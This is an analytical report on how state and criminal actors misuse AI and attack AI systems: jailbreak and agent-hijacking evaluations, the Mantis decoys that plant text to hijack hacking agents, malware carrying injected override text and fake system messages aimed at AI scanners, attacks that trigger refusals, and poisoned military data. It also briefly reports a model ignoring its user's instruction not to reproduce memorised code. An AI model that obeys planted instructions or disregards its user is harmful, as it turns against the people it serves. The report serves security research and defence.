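Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who made another party's AI system act against its owner, as a counter-AI attacker would, but it reports no state behind him. He planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which gave him the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to models from several developers. He then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.

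### State users in 2026

States or people working for them appear throughout Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none of them using Fable or Mythos, the models covered by the June export controls.

The hacking case most like GTG-1002 involves a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006, which it links to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected.

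Much of the other state use was office work for security services. A local state security bureau in China used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual on using AI for this. Two Iranian units, with 16 accounts between them, used Claude to build surveillance tools and analyse social media posts. Another user linked to Iran compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public data.

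OpenAI's reports describe similar users. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, OpenAI linked some ChatGPT accounts to Chinese law enforcement and to "cyber special operations", which included planning influence campaigns. OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China.

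All these users wanted Claude to work. Anthropic does not describe any state-linked case in which the hackers tried to make a rival's AI system err, although two of the cases are closely connected to warfare.

In one case, a Chinese defence researcher with links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to help write software for planning attacks on air defences. The software ranked radars and missile sites as targets and worked out how to assign jamming flights to them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software was meant to help blind an opponent's sensors by jamming them, and Claude was used as a programmer.

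In the other case, the Russian group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The kit could help an army hide vehicles from that drone by bringing the army closer to white-box access. Anthropic doesn't say why the hackers wanted it, and they may have meant to copy the technology. Either way, they learned about the system by stealing the kit, and no paper on jailbreaks would have given them that knowledge.

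### What a developer can do when it hosts the model

Claude is a hosted model, which means customers send requests to servers and never receive the model itself. Anthropic can therefore look for suspicious patterns, demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts, close accounts, change what the model will answer, and retrain it. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers that detect hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In one of the 2026 cases, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to the Chinese police but complied when he rephrased the request. Anthropic says it is using such findings in its training and safeguards.

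These measures have limits even on the company's own service. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve, but the operator was back within days. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his requests looked like theirs.

An attacker can also switch to another company's model. The virology platform's developer built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Developers have responded by sharing their findings with one another, but this helps only if the other model is also hosted by a company willing to act.

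### When a state runs the model itself

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. If GTG-1002 had run such a model on its own machines, the developer would have had no requests to monitor and no account to close. Retraining the model would not have changed the hackers' copy. The victims could still have detected the intrusions on their own networks.

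A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, because the effects of its refusal training are stored in its parameters. But a state can try as many prompts as it likes without anyone noticing, or train the model further until it stops refusing.

Anthropic ran into this limit in Mali. A consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The finished platform uses a language model on local machines to write dossiers on phone users. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for design work, but the company concedes that the ban does "not affect the deployed product". The Chinese researcher who wrote the jamming software had also connected it to a model on an internal network, where Anthropic's ban had no effect.

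A Chinese company's hosted service does not give a state the same privacy. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements. He thought he was using a Chinese model, but his data went to an American company. A security service that learned of this would have good reason to run its own model.

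Anthropic says Moonshot also trained its own models on Claude's answers, and it accuses six other Chinese developers of similar copying. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can pick up dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, a state can run the model on its own machines.

States have kept returning to hosted American models despite the bans, which suggests that the models they could run themselves were not yet good enough for all of this work. The hosted models will lose that advantage if the others catch up.

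Keeping jailbreak papers from a state that holds a model's parameters would do little to stop its misuse of the model. Such a state has little need for a published jailbreak because it can train the refusals away. A developer can block a published jailbreak on a model it hosts, as Anthropic did with the technique Amazon found, but not on copies that others run.

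## One evaluation of DeepSeek that measured jailbreaks and agent hijacking separately

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. In September 2025 the US government published an evaluation that separately measured how readily these models give users help they are supposed to refuse, and how readily agents built on them obey instructions planted by an outsider.

### What the evaluators tested

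The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office whose researchers later tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, ran the evaluation. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

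In the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

In the hijacking test, which took place in a simulated environment, agents working on a user's task came across malicious instructions meant to derail it. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, and others downloaded and ran malware or sent the user's login details to the attacker.

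The hijacking result is harder to interpret than the jailbreak result, although both gaps are about twelvefold (94% is almost 12 times 8%). "Twelve times more likely" could mean roughly 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. The ratio shows that DeepSeek's agents did much worse than the American ones, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

### From planted text to a wrong action

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from January 2025, traces agent hijacking to an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Websites have this problem when their software pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command. Language models have it because they receive an agent's instructions and the material the agent works on as one input.

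Suppose a woman asks an agent to check three restaurants' websites and book a table at the cheapest. The owner of the most expensive one has added a line to his page, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant that reads the page to book a table there immediately.

The software that runs the agent first assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools the agent can use (such as opening a page or making a booking), and the woman's request. The model receives this text and produces a command to open the first website. The software fetches the page and appends its words to the text. The white letters are now as visible to the model as everything else, because it receives the characters without their colours.

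The model then works out its next step from the whole text. Labels in the text mark which words came from the user and which from a website, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But the labels are part of the same input, and the priority is only a learned tendency. If it fails, the model produces a command to book the expensive restaurant, and the software carries it out because it looks just like one the woman might have wanted.

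No safeguard against dangerous requests would have stopped this, because booking a table is harmless and the developer has no rule against it. The action is wrong only because the restaurant owner asked for it instead of the woman. The steps would have been the same if the hidden line had told the agent to forward her emails to a stranger. The owner could also have lied about his prices without giving any instruction, which is closer to the problem of false data in military analysis.

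### How often planted instructions work

CAISI's January 2025 experiments show how much the measured hijacking rate depends on the attacker's preparation. The evaluators used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and puts a malicious instruction in the data it will read. The agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models at the time.

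The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks were written for the office workspace but also worked in the three other environments.

Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. An attacker can send an office assistant one email after another, but may get few chances against a military agent and may never learn whether any of them worked.

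Developers have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates don't describe current models, but newer models can still be hijacked. About a year later, CAISI helped analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, every model was hijacked at least once. That is unsurprising after so many attempts, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them.

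### Who could use each weakness

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules. If a Chinese intelligence unit runs R1-0528 on its own servers, the 94% result means that the unit's staff could easily get the model to help with malicious work. The unit's opponents gain nothing from this, and the work may well harm them.

In a hijacking, an outsider attacks the user through the user's own agent. If the same unit builds an agent on R1-0528 to sort documents from the internet, an opponent who gets text into those documents might make the agent run malware on the unit's computers, which would be a counter-AI attack. So only the hijacking result shows that someone could turn a rival's deployed agent against its operator, and the test used simulated office work, not a military system.

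Open weights make such an attack easier to prepare. A state that runs its own copy of a model escapes the developer's monitoring, but its opponents can download the same weights. This gives them white-box access to the model and lets them test as many planted instructions as they like without anyone noticing. The state can make this harder by training its copy further or by hiding which model it runs.

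Hiding which model a system runs may not help much, though. When researchers tried attacks from the Gray Swan competition on other models, they found families of "universal" attacks that often transferred between models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. CAISI suggests that the models may share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. An attacker who doesn't know which model the target runs could therefore practise on the most resistant one available.

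The operator of a hijacked DeepSeek agent may also be American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the evaluation, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that modified versions of Chinese models are spreading too. An American company that builds its email assistant on R1-0528 bears the risk of hijacking, and the attacker could be a criminal from anywhere.

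Much of the public discussion ignored this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", which describes where the developers are based, not who runs the agents. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that Chinese models are "easier to subvert". That fits both results but doesn't specify who would subvert the models or who would be harmed.

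Other readers took the evaluation as evidence that China had tampered with the models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that it contains no evidence of backdoors, surveillance mechanisms or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. He is right about this, since none of the main findings NIST lists concerns a backdoor. An agent that obeys planted text gives Beijing no privileged access, because anyone who can get the agent to read their text, including Beijing's enemies, can exploit the weakness.

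### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has kept evaluating Chinese models, but mostly for their capabilities. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Neither report includes jailbreak or hijacking results.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of another Moonshot model, covered misuse for hacking but not agent hijacking. The model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

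CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the exception. It again measured vulnerability to both jailbreaks and agent hijacking, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, did considerably better than the 2025 DeepSeek results might have suggested.

For hijacking, CAISI used a private benchmark called HijackEval, in which agents handle invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The evaluators started with 31 publicly available attacks and four malicious tasks. They used one set of scenarios to find the best attack for each model, task and type of document, then measured its success on another set, much as a real attacker would practise first. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated system that keeps searching for better attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist it for longer than the other open-weight models did,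 but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack text.

To test jailbreaks, CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for hacking help and chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make the answers it did give less detailed. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones.

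But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an exploit step by step, without openly malicious framing. Amazon's researchers found something similar with Fable 5, except that GLM-5.2 did not need a rewording.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026 after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems on hacking tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used its own tests, so these figures can't show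 whether GLM-5.3 is easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2 was.

The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. The model disregarded its user, as a hijacked model would, but nobody had planted an instruction and no outsider gained control of it.

### Whether easily jailbroken models are also easily hijacked

CAISI's results give some support to the idea that models more vulnerable to jailbreaks also tend to be more vulnerable to agent hijacking. In 2025, R1-0528 did far worse than the American models on both tests. In 2026, GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models on both.

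One explanation is that both attacks exploit the same flaw. A jailbreak uses the user's words to override the developer's rules, and a hijack uses a web page's words to override the user's request. A model that follows whichever instruction is most recent or most insistent could fail both tests. Another explanation is that a developer who spends heavily on security works on both problems, even if the work is separate. CAISI's rankings fit either explanation and cover only a handful of models.

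GLM-5.2 is also the best evidence that a model can have one weakness without the other. It worked on every exploit that CAISI asked for, yet no public attack hijacked it. The exploit tasks didn't require a jailbreak, because the model never refused. A hostile state would want this combination, a model that does whatever its operator asks and ignores instructions from outsiders. People therefore cannot infer from a model's willingness to help with hacking that its operator's enemies could easily take control of it.

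A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it resists hijacking either. CAISI reports that the two "did not correlate uniformly" in the Gray Swan competition.

A better test would change one weakness in a single model and then measure the other. Researchers could remove a model's refusals through abliteration, which edits its parameters, and then try to hijack the original and edited versions. CAISI did not test any models altered in this way. Agents may sometimes decline a planted instruction because it is obviously harmful, no matter who wrote it. If so, a state that removes the refusals from its own copy of a model to make it more useful for hacking might also make its agents easier to hijack.

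### Whether the same defences help

Many defences against jailbreaks, including refusal training and classifiers like those on Fable 5, examine what someone is asking for. They can stop a hijack only when the planted task looks dangerous. The five malicious tasks in CAISI's January 2025 experiment ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown recipient to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A classifier might catch the ransom demand, but nothing in the harmless email would trigger it. CAISI reported a high success rate for downloading and running a malicious script, so even a very damaging task can get through.

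Defences against hijacking must account for where an instruction came from and what the agent can do. An operator can block the agent from email while it reads websites, or make it ask the user before it spends money. The woman booking a restaurant would have caught the mistake if the agent had shown her its choice first. These measures do not help against a jailbreak, because the user who would approve the action is attacking the developer's rules.

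Training a model to rank instructions by source could help against both jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The developer's rules would take priority over the user's request, and the user's request over anything on a web page. But success in one part of the ranking may not carry over to the other. A model could learn to ignore commands on web pages and still comply when a user rewrites a forbidden request as fiction, since that user may never tell it to break a rule.

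### The limits of the comparison

CAISI tested the agents in simulated offices. A real operator might keep the agent off the public internet, limit its tools or require a person to approve each action, any of which would lower the rate of successful hijacks. The simulation could also make agents look safer than they are. GLM-5.2 resisted every attack, but those attacks were public, and the January 2025 experiment showed how much worse a model can do when skilled people write attacks specifically for it.

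The Chinese and American models also ran under different conditions. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra safeguards, as a customer who hosts them might. It used the American models through their developers' online services, with the same classifiers that apply to the public. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the 2025 evaluation also used locally run weights. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from safeguards that the developers' services add to the American models.

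DeepSeek's own hosting doesn't seem to make jailbreaks much harder. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro through the company's official service. Three fairly simple strategies succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Those attacks came from the user, so they don't show how well an operator's filters would stop planted instructions.

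CAISI also belongs to a government that treats China as a rival. Its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, and Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with results that don't fit this argument, and it looks for flaws in American products too. OpenAI says CAISI found vulnerabilities in its systems by chaining several exploits, which required new methods from both cybersecurity and machine learning.

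Outsiders can check some of these results. HijackEval is private, so nobody else can repeat that test exactly. But DeepSeek's weights are public, and CAISI has published its additions to AgentDojo, including the tasks that involve running malware, stealing data and sending phishing emails. A laboratory in China or anywhere else could use them to compare R1-0528 with American models.

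## Text planted to mislead or stop hostile AI hacking agents

In CAISI's tests, planted text hijacked simulated office assistants. Defenders can do the same to an AI agent that is breaking into their computers, because the agent has to read what those computers send back. A group like GTG-1002, which used Claude for hacking, could lose control of its agent this way. This case is the strongest evidence that research on attacking language models can be useful for counter-AI, because defenders would be using text to attack a language model that an adversary relies on.

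### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, an open-source program that answers an AI attacker with text meant to divert it. Mantis runs on the computer it protects, and the owner doesn't need to know which model the attacker uses or which flaw the attacker will find.

Mantis sets up decoys alongside the computer's real services. A decoy might be a file server that lets anyone log in or a web page with an obviously faulty login form. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds a message to the decoy's reply. Formatting codes make the message invisible on a person's screen, but the agent's model reads the raw characters. Mantis adds the message only after a break-in because a visitor who exploits a flaw is probably hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress.

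The message encourages the agent to complete the attack with one more step. This wording worked better than the familiar command to ignore previous instructions. In one version, the extra step is a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In the other, the agent enters a fake file system with endless folders, and searching them runs up the attacker's bill for the model.

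Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three open-source hacking agents. All three ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines that a training site rates as very easy, and the researchers ran each setup ten times. The agents captured the machine in 134 of 150 runs (89%) without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of runs. Tests with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave similar results.

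The machines were easy to break into, which makes the test harder for Mantis, because an agent that needs only a few steps may reach its goal before a decoy distracts it. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without Mantis, so its failures with Mantis would have been little evidence that Mantis works. Mantis failed mostly when an agent couldn't break into the decoy and moved on to a real service.

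Mantis can also use a hidden note in a decoy's greeting to tell the agent that the service is vulnerable. The note contains no instruction, and the researchers concede that it may not count as prompt injection. The decoy really is vulnerable, so the note lures the agent away from the real services.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work extended the attack to agents built for professional security testing. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a 100% success rate across 14 variants in which a malicious server put commands into the data it returned. Companies use such agents to look for flaws in their own systems, so criminals could also use the method against defenders.

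Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* describes tests by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor that calls AI "SI". The firm tested several models with both proprietary and open-source attack software, giving the attacking agents two hours in a controlled network. Its strongest defence cut the attackers' success by more than 95% compared with a network without deception. Techniques that disrupted the model's reasoning affected more than two-thirds of the attacker's decisions.

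Mantis's figure is the share of runs in which the defender achieved its aim, whereas Booz Allen's 95% measures something different. The firm's strongest defence combined traps with ordinary security controls, such as isolating a machine or blocking traffic, so it is unclear how much the planted text contributed. Sant-Miller doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. Booz Allen sells the defence as a product called Guile.

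The best-documented results therefore still come from models released in 2024, and newer models may be harder to divert. None of the public attacks CAISI tried in 2026 hijacked GLM-5.2. Mantis's messages are also public, so they may fail against newer models too. A defender might do better by writing new text for a particular model, as CAISI did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Malware that addresses AI analysts

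Hackers also plant text to mislead defenders' models. Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and malware authors control part of the model's input. They want to keep the model from detecting their program, much as an army wants to keep a drone from detecting a tank.

An anonymous user uploaded an early example, a program called Skynet, to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text inside the program that tells a model to forget its instructions and report that it found no malware. The text failed against both models the company tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued the analysis. Skynet looked like an unfinished prototype, and Check Point Research could only guess at its author's motives.

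SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt from a year later. It examines malware that steals passwords and browser data from Macs, and links it with high confidence to a group of hacking operations aligned with North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. The messages imitate the format an analysis tool uses to give a model instructions, so that the model will treat its session as broken and stop.

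SentinelLABS does not report whether the messages worked. VirusTotal's static scanners had not flagged the file when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but that doesn't show the messages worked, because they were aimed at language models. Still, if the attribution is right, hackers working in a state's interest have used text alone to try to make their opponents' AI fail.

Also in June 2026, the Hades campaign put malicious code into 19 packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), one file opens with instructions for a model to ignore the code below and classify the package as clean. Endor Labs describes this opening as a fake jailbreak prompt disguised as a classified briefing. It fills the first 99 lines, inside a comment that the computer skips when it runs the program.

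*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the comment also contains text about nuclear and biological weapons. A model that refuses to discuss such weapons may stop before it reaches the malicious code. There is little evidence that this works. *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one X user asked Claude Fable to scan the file and the chat paused. The article calls this test unscientific and expects properly configured scanners to do better.

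It is also uncertain who was behind Hades. A criminal group called TeamPCP had published the source code of an earlier version in May, and Zscaler warns that anyone could have reused it.

### Refusal as a way to deny service

A malware author may gain as much by getting a model to refuse to analyze a file as by getting it to wrongly report that the file is clean. Zscaler points out that some automated scanners treat a file as clean unless the model reports a problem, so a refusal lets the file through.

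Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, had already studied how to cause refusals on purpose. They looked for ways to cause false positives, in which a safeguard blocks harmless requests, whereas a jailbreak exploits false negatives, the harmful requests a safeguard lets through. An attacker who causes enough false positives shuts legitimate users out of the model.

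In their main experiment, the attacker inserts a short string into the template that a user's software adds to every request. He might do this by hacking the software or tricking the user into downloading a doctored template. To find the string, the researchers started with an openly harmful request and had an algorithm repeatedly replace and delete parts of it. The algorithm favoured versions that were short, looked harmless and still set off the safeguard.

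Adding nonsense-looking strings of about 30 characters to ordinary requests, including maths and programming questions, made Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, block more than 97% of those requests.

The results depended heavily on the target and the attacker's access to it. The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked when the string came at the end and could contain any characters.

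| Target | How the attacker found the string | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box access | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box queries | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box queries | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box queries | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Transfer from Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

A state could therefore prepare a strong attack in private if its rival uses an openly published classifier, but the same preparation would have achieved almost nothing against a closed model such as GPT-4o.

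The attack also requires access to the victim's template. An intruder who can change the template could often disable the software instead, although Zhang and colleagues argue that unexplained refusals are harder to notice. The Hades author didn't need that access, because a malware scanner has to read the files it checks. This method is more practical, but nobody has published a success rate for it.

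Stricter safeguards may make this kind of attack easier. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable to the white-box attack than the first version of Llama Guard. Fable 5's deliberately broad classifiers reduce misuse, but they probably also give malware authors more ways to stop the model from reading a file.

A state that removes the refusals from its own copy of a model avoids the problem, but it may lose some protection against hijacking. Pasquini and colleagues found that hacking agents often rejected or ignored a direct command to hand over their machines because it was recognisably malicious. A model without refusals might have obeyed, which somewhat supports the idea that removing refusals makes agents easier to hijack. The protection was weak, though, since the researchers had more success once they gave the command a simple disguise.

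### The research behind these attacks

By 2023, researchers studying prompt injection had shown that planted text could control several commercial applications built on language models. Mantis applied this method to hacking agents. Pasquini and colleagues wrote its messages by hand, in plain language, so that they would work on models the defender couldn't identify.

Other attackers seem to rely on handwritten text. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, focuses on handwritten injections because they are practical and common in real attacks. It describes computed injections as needing a lot of computing power and often transferring poorly between settings. Skynet used a stock phrase that had circulated since 2022. The phrase failed against two models, which suggests that knowing the literature isn't enough to write an injection that works.

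Jailbreak research contributed more directly to the attack on safeguards. Zhang and colleagues adapted GCG, a jailbreak algorithm published in 2023 that searches for text that makes a chosen response more likely. They chose a refusal or the word "unsafe" instead of the start of a compliant answer, which a jailbreaker would choose. They also drew on jailbreak research for their black-box method.

In this case, a published jailbreak method helped someone make an AI system fail. This gives limited support to the argument for restricting jailbreak research, because the method worked best with white-box access and its results barely transferred to GPT-4o.

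Hades used a jailbreak prompt differently. If the text about weapons was there to cause a refusal, its author needed the jailbreak to fail, so an old one that developers have learned to block would be more useful than a new one that works. The author would also need to know which subjects make a model refuse, but anyone can find that out by asking the model about them. Keeping new jailbreaks secret would therefore do little to prevent this use.

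Writing the fake error messages in macOS.Gaslight required knowing how analysis tools present files to a model. Its author could have learned that from the tools themselves, without reading any research on jailbreaks.

However, jailbreaks and injections partly overlap. *AgentVisor* notes that handwritten tricks work both when a user types them and when an outsider plants them in data. A paper on getting a chatbot to disregard its developer's instructions could therefore help someone write a planted message. *Mantis* found that telling an agent to disregard its instructions was less effective than a message that fitted what the agent was already trying to do. A jailbreak paper would be less likely to teach someone how to write that second kind of message.

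### How well the counter-measures hold

Owners of AI agents can screen incoming text before the agent acts on it. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a second language model to find and delete planted instructions. Without a defence, attacks in the AgentDojo test framework succeeded 55% of the time against an agent running on GPT-4.1. The paper reports that the filter detected injected text accurately, even with the much older GPT-3.5 as the second model, and that it withstood attacks designed to evade it. That last claim needs independent testing, because CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded far more often than existing ones.

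*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defences for AI agents, finds that training models to rank instructions by source reduces the risk but does not remove it. Researchers had mostly tested this training on models answering prompts, not on working agents. Processing outside data separately from an agent's instructions is effective but makes it harder for the agent to combine information from different sources. The review concludes that existing studies establish "partial risk reduction, not a general solution".

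Malware scanners are easier to protect. Zscaler advises companies to keep file contents separate from the scanner's instructions and to run further checks on any file that a model refuses to read. A refusal then no longer helps a malicious file get past the scanner, although an attacker could still create extra work by causing many refusals. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, conventional scanners still detect Hades because they match patterns in the code or monitor what it does when it runs.

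SentinelLABS advises builders of analysis tools to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model altogether. The owner of a hacking agent can't do that, because the agent has to read its target's replies to decide what to do next. Running the agent on an isolated machine leaves the defender little to gain from a counterattack, but the agent may still get stuck in the endless folders. The owner can also tell the agent to avoid Mantis's known decoys, or filter out Mantis's published messages, but this works only until defenders write new decoys and messages.

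A person watching the agent would notice thousands of meaningless folders, so Pasquini and colleagues expect attackers to bring back human supervision. They count that as a success for the defender, because supervision makes automated attacks slower and more expensive to run on many targets at once.

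## False data fed to military decision-support systems

Mantis and the malware authors reached an opponent's model through text it had to read. A military decision-support system also reads a lot of material written by outsiders, some of whom may be the enemy. An enemy who gets false data into such a system could mislead the people who rely on it without breaking into the software.

### What the Maven Smart System does

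The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images, maps and other data for commanders and analysts in US and allied forces. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* (2026), users identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results in one interface.

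Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. They also say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading all of it would take 12,500 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours a day. Most of this text can therefore reach a person only after software has selected or summarised it.

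More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Maven can propose targets, but Palantir says that people select and approve every one, according to *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart. Human approval is a weak protection if the person approving has the same bad data as the software. Early in the war, an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Military Times reports that sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN the military had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did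 not show the school. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people for the strike. None of these accounts mentions an enemy planting the error. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### What a jailbreak would achieve

The people who type into Maven are its own operators. An analyst who jailbroke a language model inside the system might get help with surveillance that the developer forbids. This would be misuse, but it would not help an enemy defeat the system.

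A spy who stole one of the 100,000 accounts would probably use it to read American plans, which requires the system to work properly. He could also enter false reports under the stolen name, but he wouldn't need a jailbreak because the system would treat him as a trusted user.

An enemy without an account on a decision-support system has to attack it through its data. *The Data Is the Target*, an article carried by Homeland Security News Wire, explains why this is becoming easier. These systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own sensor data and secret intelligence with commercial and public information. An enemy would struggle to alter an American satellite's images but can publish false information on a web page.

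### The Chinese ship

The article's main example of this danger is a Chinese commercial ship that American forces nearly boarded. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated through the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

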